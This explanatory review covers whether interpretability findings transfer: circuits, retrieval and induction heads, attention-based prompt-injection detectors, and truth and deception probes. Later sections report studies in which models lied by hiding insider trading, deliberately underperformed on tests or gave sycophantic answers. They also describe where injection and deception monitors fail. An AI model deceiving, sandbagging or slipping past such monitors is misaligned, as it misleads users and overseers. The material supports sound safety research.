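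The papers also made different changes to the task. Makou and colleagues kept the structure of the prompt and replaced the words, while Rai and colleagues changed the number of people, the position of the item in question or the kind of label. The results agree where the tasks are nearly the same. Continuing a repeated sequence is very similar to the copying task, and is the only task on which all of Rai and colleagues' pairs transferred both ways. When Makou and colleagues did change the structure, by removing the ten words in the middle of the prompt, transfer efficiency in a 160-million-parameter model was still 97%.

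Even in Rai and colleagues' data, overlap between circuits predicts little about transfer. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way. Only pairs that failed both ways differed noticeably, at 0.45. Circuits from two halves of the same version had an overlap of 0.58, so a large part of the difference between any two circuits comes from the sample of prompts.

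The 86 one-way transfers are harder to interpret. The largest Pythia model showed a similar pattern in the copying experiment, where circuits found on rarer words scored 92% on more common ones, but those found on more common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. That would probably count as a one-way transfer under the shortfall rule. Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to circuit size, since the rare-word circuits kept more edges and included most of the edges in the common-word circuits. Rai and colleagues gave every circuit the same share of edges, so size can't explain their results. But a circuit for a harder version of the task could still contain what an easier version needs plus something extra, which would produce one-way transfer without two separate mechanisms. Rai and colleagues accept this and base their claim of distinct mechanisms on the seven two-way failures.

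The choice of measure could also explain some of the disagreement. A circuit can lose half of its logit difference and still rank the right answer first, so an accuracy test may miss a partial loss that a logit-difference test would detect. Finding out how much this matters would require applying both measures to the same circuits.

I think changing the vocabulary doesn't change the copying mechanism, but changing the structure of a prompt or the kind of label can change which parts of the model perform the task. There is still little evidence that a model uses completely separate mechanisms for two versions of one task.

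### Does every template have its own circuit?

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) argue in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because people can express a task in endless ways and models use different circuits for different templates.

They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts, written in various templates, and measured how much the circuits overlapped. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits in the same group and almost none between circuits in different groups. They report that circuits also depended on the template in Pythia-160M and in two other tasks, including indirect object identification.

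This evidence is mostly about edges, which the copying experiment showed to be an unreliable guide to function. Still, an overlap near zero is far below the 0.37 between interchangeable copying circuits, and the high overlap within each group makes it unlikely that the split is noise from using one prompt at a time. The paper has no systematic transfer test between the two groups, only one suggestive case. The researchers used a circuit found on one sentence to push the model towards plural verbs on another, and the model moved towards singular verbs instead, but a single case can't show how common this is.

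Some of the variation comes from the search method, and here the paper offers an improvement. The method that Rai and colleagues used, EAP-IG, moves the input in K small steps from the counterfactual to the real prompt. At each step k it calculates a gradient g(k), which says how strongly a small change in an edge's activity a(k) would affect the answer. The new method, CEAP, uses the same gradients but weights them differently:

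EAP-IG score = ((a(K) − a(0)) / K) × Σ g(k)

CEAP score = Σ g(k) × (a(k+1) − a(k))

Both sums run from k = 0 to K − 1. EAP-IG gives every step the same weight, while CEAP gives more weight to the steps where the activity changed. Suppose an edge's activity goes from 0 to 1 in two steps, all of it in the second, and the gradients are 4 and 0. EAP-IG gives the edge a score of 2, while CEAP gives it 0 because its activity changed only in the second step, when it no longer affected the answer.

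When Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from the same template, CEAP's circuits matched each other at least as closely as EAP-IG's did, and often more closely. The circuits still differed between templates with CEAP, the method that revealed the two groups.

They also considered whether sparse models, in which training forces most parameters to zero, would have to use one circuit for all templates. The circuits for different templates overlapped more as models became sparser. But the overlap between different tasks rose about as much on one of the two tasks they compared, so the models may have been reusing the same few parts for everything.

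The paper also explains why faithfulness can vary widely between individual prompts. For one agreement sentence, a circuit with 31 edges missed the perfect score of 1 by 0.27, and larger circuits missed it by as much as 80. The full model scored the right verb only slightly above the wrong one in that sentence, so the faithfulness formula divided by a number close to zero. Rai and colleagues had to discard a pair of versions because of the same problem, which gave one of them a noise floor of about 1.22.

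### An agreement circuit tested on natural sentences

A more demanding test than rewriting the templates is to use sentences that nobody wrote for the experiment. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, for a very small circuit in Pythia-1b made up of one attention head and 18 neurons (individual units of the feed-forward networks). Ten neurons process the subject of the sentence, the head carries the subject's number (singular or plural) to the end of the prompt, and the other eight neurons help to choose the verb. The researchers found the circuit using templated phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet", which should continue with "are" even though the nearest noun is singular.

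They measured the model's preference as G, the logarithm of the probability of the right verb divided by that of the wrong one, and used it to define two scores:

necessity = (G − G(average)) / G

sufficiency = (G − G(swapped)) / (G − G(other))

G(average) is the preference after they replace the circuit's activity with its average. G(swapped) is the preference after they replace that activity with the circuit's activity on the same phrase with the subject's number changed, such as "The key to the cabinet". G(other) is the intact model's preference on that other phrase, for the same pair of verbs. On the original template, G was 3.48, G(average) was 0.76, G(swapped) was −2.29, and G(other) was −3.48. Necessity was therefore (3.48 − 0.76)/3.48 = 78%, and sufficiency was (3.48 + 2.29)/(3.48 + 3.48) = 83%.

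The rest of the model stays intact in both tests, so these percentages aren't comparable with faithfulness scores. The researchers also chose the circuit partly by hand and don't present it as the model's complete mechanism for agreement.

They then tested the unchanged circuit on other sentences, including subject relative clauses ("the keys that open the door"), object relative clauses ("the keys that the guard carries") and 80 examples based on Wikipedia text. They made the counterfactuals for the Wikipedia examples by hand, for instance by changing "The peak of the roof" to "The peaks of the roof".

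| Sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Original template | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause | 76% | 80% |
| Nothing between subject and verb | 67% | 78% |
| Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |

The Wikipedia result is the most important one here because those sentences share no template with the data used to find the circuit. They vary in length and topic, and some have long phrases between the subject and the verb. A mechanism that depended on the original template would probably have done much worse.

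The result holds for one trained model. Ten training runs of the smaller Pythia-410m each ended with a different head contributing most to agreement. Even in Pythia-1b, the head that contributed most changed during training, long after the model had learned to choose the right verb.

The circuit also failed within its own task when Yao and colleagues appended an adverb, though it held up under most of their other changes to the templates and on new nouns and verbs. Natural sentences are a good test of whether a circuit works on typical text, but changing a template one element at a time makes failures like this easier to find.

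## Attention heads found on a synthetic task and tested on real ones

Researchers usually test circuits on tasks close to the original, because their methods need matched pairs of prompts with short answers. Single attention heads are easier to test on less similar tasks. Researchers can disable heads found on a synthetic task while the model answers questions about news articles, and see whether it makes more mistakes. Retrieval heads, which copy the hidden sentence in a needle-in-a-haystack test, are a good example because several teams have tested them outside that task.

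### How the retrieval score works

Wu and colleagues, the team that named retrieval heads (and not the one that developed CEAP), scored every head by how often it copies. They checked each token the model wrote as it repeated the needle. A head gets credit for a token if its highest attention weight falls on that same token inside the needle. The score is

retrieval score = |g ∩ k| / |k|

where k is the set of tokens in the needle and g is the set of tokens the head copied. Suppose the needle is "eat a sandwich in Dolores Park" and every word is one token:

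| Model writes | Head A's highest weight is on | Head B's highest weight is on |
|---|---|---|
| eat | eat | start of the text |
| a | sandwich | start of the text |
| sandwich | sandwich | start of the text |
| in | start of the text | start of the text |
| Dolores | Dolores | Dolores |
| Park | Park | start of the text |

Head A copied four of the six tokens, so its score is 0.67. Head B copied one and scores 0.17. When the model wrote "a", head A's highest attention weight was inside the needle but on the wrong word, so that token did not count toward its score.

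Wu and colleagues ran 600 tests on each model, combining three needles, 20 text lengths and 10 depths, and averaged each head's scores. They counted any head with an average of at least 0.1 as a retrieval head. Between 45% and 73% of heads, depending on the model, never copied anything. In a long-context version of Llama 2 7B, 12 heads copied at least one token in every test.

The scores changed little when developers trained a model further, for example to turn it into a chatbot. The correlation between the original model's scores and the new model's was above 0.8. Models from different families had a correlation below 0.1, which Wu and colleagues attribute to differences in training. But heads are numbered arbitrarily, so the correlation would be low even if two families had equivalent heads.

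### Disabling retrieval heads

Wu and colleagues then disabled the highest-scoring heads and tested the models on needles they hadn't used to find those heads. Disabling 50 heads, about 5% of the total, brought every model's needle score below 50%. Disabling the same number of random heads did much less damage. The models failed gradually as more heads were disabled. With only the strongest disabled, a model might mention the sandwich but leave out Dolores Park, and with more disabled, it recommended the Golden Gate Bridge instead.

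For a more realistic test, they used one model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. They took paragraphs from recent news articles, so that the model couldn't know the answers from training, and had GPT-4 write a question and answer about each. They scored the model's answers with F1, which reflects how many words an answer shares with the correct one. Masking retrieval heads lowered F1 by 9.2% and 23.1% in the two results they report, while masking random heads had no significant effect.

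Nobody had used news articles to choose the heads, so this is a transfer, though not to a very different test. The same researchers built both tests, and answering a question written from a single paragraph still requires the model to find one passage and extract the answer.

Wu and colleagues also masked retrieval heads on tasks that depend less on looking things up in the prompt. They used the broad exam MMLU, the maths problems in GSM8K, and MuSiQue, which has questions that require several facts. Masking made little difference when the model had to answer immediately, and Wu and colleagues think this is because it was answering mostly from stored knowledge. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, masking hurt performance considerably because the model missed facts in the question.

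This contrast supports their account, but a model of this size probably solves few GSM8K problems without writing out steps, so its score could not have fallen much. MMLU is a better comparison because the model can answer many of its questions from memory.

### Heads that find a passage without copying it

A head can help a model find information without copying any of it. If a contract says that rent is due "on the first of each month" and the model answers "monthly", no head has copied the answer. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, argue that the retrieval score misses such heads. Their alternative, QRScore, measures how much attention a head directs from the question to the relevant passages:

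QRScore(h) = (1/|q|) Σ A(i, j), summed over every token i in the question and every token j in the relevant passages

Here |q| is the number of tokens in the question and A(i, j) is the weight that head h assigns from token i to token j. Suppose a question has three tokens, and in one head they put 60%, 20% and 10% of their attention on the relevant passage. The head's QRScore is (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1)/3 = 0.3. The formula doesn't use the model's answer, so a head can score well without copying.

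Zhang and colleagues also replaced the needle test with more realistic data. They chose heads using 70 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark about long chat histories, or 128 from Natural Questions, which pairs real search queries with Wikipedia passages.

The researchers tested the heads by using them as a search engine. They split a long text into passages, ranked the passages by the average QRScore of 16 heads, and gave the model only the top few. (They subtracted each passage's score when the question was just "N/A", since some passages attract attention whatever the question is.) With Llama-3.1-8B, this raised accuracy by more than 10%, compared with giving the model the whole text, on both LongMemEval and CLIPPER, a set of claims about books. CLIPPER is the stronger test because the researchers chose the heads using 70 LongMemEval questions, although they left those questions out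 of the evaluation.

Only 8 of the top 32 heads by QRScore were also in the top 32 by retrieval score. The model has 1,024 heads, so two random sets of 32 would share about one. The difference doesn't seem to come from the sample of questions, since the top 64 heads from three separate samples of Natural Questions had 51 to 53 in common. Masking the 32 QRScore heads, which Zhang and colleagues found on chat histories, made the model fail the needle test almost completely. Masking the 32 retrieval-score heads, which were found on the needle test itself, did much less damage. In Qwen2.5-7B, the difference in damage was clear with 16 heads masked but smaller with 32.

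Since QRScore and the realistic data are separate changes, either could explain the improvement. Zhang and colleagues tested this by also calculating QRScore on needle tests. The table shows how well each set of heads ranked passages on BEIR, a collection of search benchmarks, and how many of the relevant passages it found on LongMemEval:

| Scoring rule and data for choosing heads | Llama, BEIR | Llama, LongMemEval | Qwen, BEIR | Qwen, LongMemEval |
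|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval score, needle test | 43.4 | 81.5 | 27.4 | 70.7 |
| QRScore, needle test | 46.8 | 83.4 | 30.9 | 79.7 |
| QRScore, Natural Questions | 47.5 | 83.9 | 31.9 | 80.2 |
| QRScore, LongMemEval | 47.1 | 85.6 | 32.1 | 83.2 |

Changing the rule for choosing heads while keeping the needle test added between 1.9 and 9.0 points. Then switching the data from needles to Natural Questions added only 0.5 points on LongMemEval for both models. Choosing heads on LongMemEval added more (2.2 and 3.5 points), but part of that gain may come from choosing and testing on the same benchmark. The needle test was therefore a fairly good place to look for heads, and most of the problem came from requiring them to copy.

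These benchmark results show that the heads' attention identifies relevant passages, much as a probe would. Zhang and colleagues masked the heads only on needle tests, so the results don't show whether the model relies on them to answer the benchmark questions.

### Synthetic context extension

Developers can train a model on artificial long documents so that it can handle longer texts, a method called synthetic context extension. *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (Zhao, Yin and Durrett, 2025) examines whether artificial and real documents train the same attention heads, and whether that explains how well the model performs afterwards.

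They extended Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, training only the attention heads. There were three tasks: answering a question from one paragraph (MDQA), linking three facts (MuSiQue), and naming the two documents out of ten that support a statement (SummHay Citation). For each task they made five synthetic training sets. Some used fluent text from a language model, and the most artificial contained only lists or dictionaries of four-character codes. Every model then took the real test. The Llama results, in F1, were:

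| Training data | MDQA | MuSiQue | SummHay Citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Codes only | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Most realistic synthetic set | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| Best synthetic set | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| Real data | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.81 |

More realistic synthetic datasets did not reliably work better. On MDQA, the model did worse after training on the most realistic one than it did without training.

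The heads were a better guide on two of the tasks. After training on real MuSiQue data, 129 of Llama's heads had a retrieval score above zero. After training on the best synthetic set there were 112, and after training on codes only 74, most of which were also among the 129. Zhao and colleagues calculated what share of the real-data heads each training set had produced, then correlated this share with F1 on the real task:

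| Model | MDQA | MuSiQue | SummHay Citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Mistral | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.82 |

These are Spearman correlations, so here a mechanistic measurement predicts a ranking, although of training sets instead of architectures. For Llama on SummHay Citation, the measurement ranked the training sets in exactly the right order. It was nearly useless on MDQA, even though that task, which requires finding one paragraph among many, is the most like a needle test. With so few training sets per task, all six figures are very uncertain. Zhao and colleagues report a closer relationship when they also consider how strongly each head copied.

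But having the right heads wasn't enough. Zhao and colleagues patched activity from the model trained on real data into the models trained on synthetic data. In the Llama model trained on codes for MDQA, patching the heads that both models used for retrieval raised F1 from 0.48 to 0.73. Patching heads that only the real-data model used gave 0.43, and patching random heads gave 0.50. The codes had apparently trained some of the right heads, but badly, perhaps because earlier parts of the model passed them different information.

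Zhao and colleagues conclude that patching the shared heads works best, but this is a tendency with large exceptions. The shared heads did best in 11 of the 17 Llama comparisons, with one tie. In another MDQA model, random heads did best (0.70, against 0.51 for the shared heads).

The study also gives a reason to doubt that "retrieval heads" are a single group. Zhao and colleagues compared sets of head scores using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same pattern. For Llama, the similarity was 0.84 between MDQA and MuSiQue, which both require copying an answer. On SummHay Citation, they separately scored heads that copied the document number and heads that attended to the supporting text, and the similarity between those two sets of scores was 0.08. Locating evidence and copying an answer seem to involve mostly different heads, which fits Zhang and colleagues' objection to the copying rule.

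### Training a model to use its retrieval heads

If retrieval heads matter for realistic tasks, strengthening them should improve performance on those tasks. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, tested this with a method called RetMask. They used needle tests to find a model's retrieval heads, then had the model answer ordinary chat prompts twice, once normally and once with those heads masked. They then trained the model to prefer the normal answers.

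They evaluated the result on HELMET, the benchmark that combines recall tests with more realistic tasks. As a control, they repeated the procedure with the same number of randomly chosen heads that weren't retrieval heads. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's scores on texts of 128,000 tokens:

| Training | Average | Recall | Citations | Re-ranking | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.40 | 95.13 | 3.09 | 13.73 | 27.81 |
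| Other heads masked | 47.19 | 96.69 | 3.45 | 11.38 | 34.62 |
| Retrieval heads masked | 48.68 | 95.44 | 5.25 | 18.16 | 33.45 |

About a third of the 2.28-point gain also appeared in a control that masked heads unrelated to copying. The control did better on summaries, so the improvement there isn't evidence about retrieval heads. The gains in re-ranking search results and writing citations are evidence about them, because the control did much worse on both, although a citation score of 5.25 out of 100 is still very poor. A second set of chat prompts gave nearly the same average, 48.83, compared with 47.34 for the control.

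After training, the retrieval scores of the masked heads had risen by 0.051 on average and those of the other heads by 0.001. This makes it more plausible that the masked heads caused the improvement. The training examples were short, with prompts averaging 64 tokens and answers 495.

The evidence from other models is weaker. RetMask improved Qwen3-8B from 44.73 to 45.62 at 128,000 tokens, but training with completely random heads masked gave 45.86. At shorter lengths, RetMask was clearly better than the random version. Two Olmo-3 models also improved at every length tested, by between 0.16 and 1.78 points. Ma and Okazaki suggest that the method works best when a few heads do most of the copying, as in Llama, because otherwise the remaining heads can compensate. This explanation is reasonable, but they have only four models to support it.

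### Induction heads on web text

Induction heads continue repeated text, as in the "Dursley" example, by attending to whatever followed the current token earlier. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, looked for them with 2,000 sequences of random tokens, each containing one such repetition. A head's selectivity is

selectivity = attention on the target / (1/(T − k))

where T is the number of tokens and k is the number of target positions. With 256 tokens and one target, a head that puts 40% of its attention on the target has a selectivity of 0.4 × 255 = 102. Xu selected heads with a selectivity of at least 50, disabled them together and compared the damage with that from equally many random heads in the same layers.

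In OLMoE, a model with 7 billion parameters, four heads qualified. Disabling them lowered accuracy on the random sequences from 4.8% to zero, while disabling the random heads lowered it to 1.3%. Accuracy started so low that the first drop could not have been larger, which limited how much the two results could differ.

Xu then disabled the same four heads on ordinary web text, at positions where the next token had appeared earlier. This reduced accuracy 7.5 times as much as disabling the random heads did, and reduced the correct token's logit 13.5 times as much. The effect of disabling the four heads, relative to random heads, was therefore larger on real text than on the data used to find them. In Pythia-410M, disabling induction heads found on random sequences also made predictions worse at such positions in natural text.

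The exact ratios are unreliable, however, because Xu generally drew the random heads only once. In a later check on a larger set of heads in Pythia-1B, nine random draws gave accuracies from 0.65% to 36.05% on the synthetic task, where the intact model scored 4.05%. Some draws lowered accuracy and others raised it several times over, and Xu couldn't find out why. The draws for OLMoE ranged from 3.85% to 15.60%. A different draw on web text could have made the ratio much larger or smaller than 7.5.

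### Reusing heads for a different task

Attention heads found on one synthetic task might do the same job in another. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared indirect object identification with a task about coloured objects. In the second task, the model reads that there is a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter on a table, and must give the colour of the pencil. They used GPT-2 medium because GPT-2 small did too poorly on the coloured-objects task, and first confirmed that the larger model has a circuit for indirect object identification similar to the one in GPT-2 small.

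Merullo and colleagues searched for the important heads on the name and colour tasks and found that 25 of 32 (78%) were the same. Many of the heads that copy the right name also copy the right colour. The tasks differ mainly in how the model chooses what to copy. Some heads suppress the repeated name in the name task, while three other heads pick out the object in the question in the colour task. When the researchers blocked those three heads from attending to the question, accuracy on the colour task fell from 49.6% to 35%, about what the model would get by guessing among three colours. When they blocked three random heads from the same layers instead, accuracy was 49.9%.

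Overlap between two sets of heads is weak evidence that they do the same thing, so Merullo and colleagues also tested this with an intervention. The heads that suppress the repeated name were active on the colour task too, but they suppressed all the colours. When the researchers adjusted four heads to behave as they do with names, accuracy on the colour task rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the copying heads responded as the indirect object circuit predicts. The intervention had to specify which colours were wrong, so the model didn't become better at the task by itself. But the result is good evidence that this part of the mechanism works on inputs other than names.

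Both tasks are still short templates with a few candidate answers. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) tried to move from their own templates to a benchmark made by others. They studied how Llama-3-70B-Instruct tracks what characters in a story believe. Their dataset, CausalToM, consists of simple stories in which two characters change objects, sometimes without seeing each other do it. They found that the model labels the characters and objects by their order in the story and later uses these labels to look up the answer.

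They then checked BigToM, an existing benchmark of stories about beliefs, and found signs of the same process. But its stories lack the matching structure that their interventions need, so they could repeat only some of the experiments and called the evidence preliminary.

### Heads that detect prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in material the model will read, such as an email, hoping that the model will obey it. Attention Tracker, a detection method from 2025, relies on the observation that such instructions draw attention away from the user's request. For each head it calculates

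focus = A(I) / (A(I) + A(D))

where A(I) is the head's attention to the user's instruction and A(D) is its attention to the data. The method keeps heads whose focus drops sharply under attack: the average drop must be more than four times the sum of the standard deviations with and without an attack. It then averages the focus of the selected heads and treats a low average as a sign of an attack. Its developers chose the heads once, on synthetic examples from GPT-4, and claimed that they would work on any dataset.

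Kawasaki and Lee (2026) tested that claim with five models in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*. With heads chosen on the synthetic examples, average AUROC was 0.97 on deepset (a collection of short attacks), 0.89 on attacks against an email assistant, and 0.72 on a benchmark of agents that use tools. On AgentDojo, where the attacks are buried in long outputs from an agent's tools, it was 0.57, close to guessing.

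The obvious explanation is that the synthetic examples were too simple. But when Kawasaki and Lee chose the heads on AgentDojo itself, the average rose only to 0.62. They then tried a different classifier, which uses every head and gives more weight to those that separate attacks from harmless data more cleanly. These are the average AUROCs on AgentDojo:

| Method | Trained on synthetic data | Trained on AgentDojo |
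|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Weighted classifier | 0.62 | 0.94 |

Changing only the data or only the method helped slightly, while changing both nearly solved the problem. One reason is that Attention Tracker uses only heads whose focus drops under attack. In Qwen2-1.5B on AgentDojo, focus rose in about 42% of heads, all of which the selection rule discards. The classifier can use these heads, but it has to learn to identify them from suitable examples, and on the simpler datasets focus rose in almost none of the useful heads.

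So the selection rule was a problem here, as it was for retrieval heads, but this time the synthetic data was too. The exact figures are uncertain because Kawasaki and Lee had only 51 AgentDojo samples for training and testing combined.

### Controls for disabling heads

Disabling attention heads can lower performance for reasons other than the proposed mechanism. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) checked several of these reasons in GPT-2 small, mainly on the task of continuing a repeated sequence of four words.

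The first possible error is to disable something other than the intended head. A layer joins its heads' outputs into one list, then mixes them by multiplying the list by a matrix. If two heads output 2 and 5, and the matrix turns these into their sum and difference, the result is (7, −3). Disabling the first head correctly means setting the 2 to zero before the mixing, which gives (5, −5). Setting the first number to zero after the mixing gives (0, −3), which doesn't correspond to removing either head.

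Huang found this error in existing code. Across the model's 144 heads, the effects measured in the wrong place were almost uncorrelated with the correct ones (0.057), and the two methods had none of their five most important heads in common. A researcher whose code has this error could therefore carefully test heads outside the synthetic task without ever having disabled them.

Accuracy can also hide an intervention's effect when it starts near 0% or 100%. GPT-2 small got 0% of a set of addition problems right, so no intervention could have lowered its accuracy. On the copying task it got 99.5%, so a head could become much less useful without changing many answers. Huang therefore used the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the right answer, which can change in both cases. This measure would also have helped in Xu's synthetic test, where accuracy started below 5%.

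Researchers should choose heads on one set of examples and measure their effect on another, because the heads with the largest effects in any sample rank highly partly by luck. Huang chose five heads on 100 copying examples and tested them on 100 others. The ranking of all 144 heads was almost identical in both sets (ρ = 0.974), so luck mattered little here.

Next comes the comparison with random heads, which should involve many draws. Disabling different layers does different amounts of damage, so some of the comparisons should also take heads from the same layers as the chosen ones. Huang made 1,000 draws of each kind:

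| Heads | Average drop in log-probability per head | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Five chosen heads | 0.412 | 0.353 to 0.474 |
| Five random heads | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Five random heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

The first range is a 95% interval, and the other two cover the middle 90% of the draws. No draw of either kind matched the chosen heads, so their effect is clearly not typical of heads in general. Huang measured each head's effect once and then averaged the effects over different sets of five heads. This saves compute because the model doesn't have to be run again for each draw, but it ignores any interaction between heads.

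Even so, the heads may not be specific to copying. Disabling them also lowered the log-probability of the right answers to the addition problems, by about 0.27, so the effect on copying was only 1.5 times as large. Mechanistic Validity's checklist requires at least three times. Randomly chosen heads produced as large a difference between the two tasks in about 8% of draws, and in 27% when Huang repeated the experiment with 500 examples. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, the chosen heads passed this test. Addition is also an awkward comparison for GPT-2 small because the model can't add.

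A good test of retrieval heads would compare questions about the prompt with questions that the model answers from memory at least as reliably. If masking the heads lowers accuracy only on questions about the prompt, and masking many random sets of heads from the same layers lowers accuracy on neither type, general harm to the model is unlikely to explain the drop.

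## Probes trained on one dataset and tested on another

A probe is easier to transfer than a circuit or a set of attention heads. It needs no matched pairs of prompts, so researchers can apply it to any text the model can process. The most common kind, a linear probe, gives each text the score

score = w·h + b

Here h is the model's list of numbers for the text at one layer. Training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the constant b. The weights define a direction in the model's activity, and the score measures how far h lies along that direction. In a transfer test, w and b stay fixed.

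Researchers have run many such tests on probes for truthfulness and lying, because developers want to know when a model writes something it internally represents as false.

### The cross-dataset matrix

Researchers often train one probe on each of several datasets and test every probe on all of them. The results form a matrix with a row for each training dataset and a column for each test dataset. The diagonal contains the home scores, on new items from the training dataset, and the other cells contain the transfer scores. *TriLens* (2026) gives average AUROCs for three detectors of hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) on four benchmarks:

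| Detector | Home benchmark | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| TriLens | 0.907 | 0.848 |
| ICR Probe | 0.825 | 0.738 |
| SAPLMA | 0.778 | 0.678 |

A probe's high score on new items from its training dataset is weak evidence of what it has learned, because items built from the same templates share the same quirks. In *Do Knowledge- and Reasoning-Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?*, Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad (2026) demonstrated this with a meaningless label. They split 16 exam subjects into two groups alphabetically and trained a probe to tell the groups apart. When the training and test questions came from the same subjects, the probe scored 0.802 (macro-F1, where guessing gives about 0.5). On subjects it hadn't seen, it scored 0.574, which is consistent with chance. The probe had apparently learned to recognise each subject and match it to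 its group.

Published benchmarks can have similar problems. *PARALLAX* (2026) found that teacher forcing, in which researchers feed a model prewritten text instead of letting it write its own, had raised the AUROC of hallucination detectors on four of six widely used datasets, by up to 0.43. With this artefact controlled, most established detectors fell to near chance.

### Five kinds of truth and five kinds of lie

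Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, built an unusually varied matrix for Llama-3.3-70B. Five of their datasets contain true and false claims about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Three more, from earlier research, contain lies the model told while playing a role, hiding insider trading or deliberately underperforming on a test.

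They made the other two themselves. One contains sycophantic lies, in which the model gives up its own answer to agree with the user. They asked the model science and maths questions, then asked again after a user with an impressive biography named an answer. Each lie is paired with an honest case that has the same biography and question, but in which the user names the answer the model had already given.

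The other dataset prompts the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so the user expects false statements, and true statements count as lies.

| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one dataset | New items from that dataset | Above 0.95 |
| Definitions | Empirical facts | 0.99 |
| Sycophantic lies | Definitions | 0.60 |
| The kinds of truth | Sycophantic or inverted lies | About 0.55 |
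| Inverted lies | The five kinds of truth | About 0.28 |

Probes transferred well among the five kinds of truth but poorly to and from sycophantic and inverted lies. The 0.28 is worse than chance, so the probe usually ranked the texts the wrong way round, and reversing its scores would give 0.72. The labels could explain part of this, since a probe that learned to recognise literal truth from the inverted data would have learned to label it as lying. But literal truth can't be the whole explanation, because probes trained on the five kinds of truth would then have scored well below 0.5 on inverted lies, and they scored about 0.55.

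Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the domains together. It did well on every dataset, about as well as the best probe trained on a single dataset.

### Why failed transfer doesn't rule out a shared direction

An invented example shows how both results can occur. Suppose the model's activity has two features, g and s. In both datasets, A and B, g is +1 for honest texts and −1 for lies. In A, s is +3 for honest texts and −3 for lies, but in B these signs are reversed.

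A simple way to train a probe is to subtract the average activity for lies from the average for honest texts and use the difference as the weights. On A, this gives a weight of 2 for g and 6 for s. An honest text in A then scores 2 × 1 + 6 × 3 = 20, and a lie scores −20. In B, an honest text scores 2 × 1 + 6 × (−3) = −16, and a lie scores 16. The AUROC falls from 1 to 0, although g alone would separate honest texts from lies perfectly in both datasets. The probe relied on s because s was stronger in its training data. If A and B are the same size and the researcher trains on both, the differences in s cancel, the weights become 2 and 0, and the probe uses only g.

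But successful joint training doesn't prove that a shared feature exists. Suppose one feature separates honest texts from lies only in A, another does so only in B, and each is zero in the other dataset. Joint training gives both features equal weight, and the resulting probe works perfectly on A and B even though they share no such feature. It would fail on a third dataset where a different feature separates honest texts from lies. A stricter test is to leave one kind of lie out of joint training and then try the probe on it.

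Ying and colleagues found some further evidence that directions of different generality coexist. They removed the joint probe's direction from the model's activity, trained another joint probe on what was left, and repeated this several times. The first direction classified between 85% and 100% of items correctly, depending on the domain. After removing the general directions, they still found directions that worked well in one domain but were close to chance in the others. This shows that narrow directions exist, but the general ones could still be combinations of narrow ones, as the researchers suggest.

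It's also risky to compare two probes by the angle between their weights. The usual measure, cosine similarity, was near zero for most pairs of domains, including definitions and empirical facts, where transfer was almost perfect. Most of the 8,192 numbers in the model's list hardly vary in a way that matters to the probe, but they all affect the angle. Ying and colleagues used a version that takes this into account:

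similarity = w(A)ᵀ Σ w(B) / √(w(A)ᵀ Σ w(A) × w(B)ᵀ Σ w(B))

where Σ is the covariance of the model's activity on the test data. This explained 98% of the variation in transfer scores, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The result is less surprising than it sounds, because the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test items. If the home probe is nearly perfect, another probe whose scores closely track it must also do well.

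Transfer also depends on the model's training. Probes trained on four of the kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in two Llama models before chat training, but 0.62 and 0.59 after it.

The prompt can affect how well a probe transfers between datasets. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on arithmetic transferred better to factual recall when the prompt told the model to judge whether a statement was true.

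### One deception probe or several?

If different lies have different internal signs, a monitor may need several probes. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested this on ten datasets of responses from Gemma 2 9B. They trained each probe on simple factual statements, each presented once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to deceive. They ignored the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe would learn the effect of the instruction, not whether the statement was true.

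In a trial of 2,000 probes, the wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts accounted for 2.5%. The researchers therefore wrote pairs of instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as concealment, bluffing and white lies.

| Probe | Average AUROC on the ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe overall | 0.721 |
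| Best targeted probe for each dataset | 0.797 |

By contrast, probes trained and tested on the same evaluation dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Those scores alone would make the problem look almost solved.

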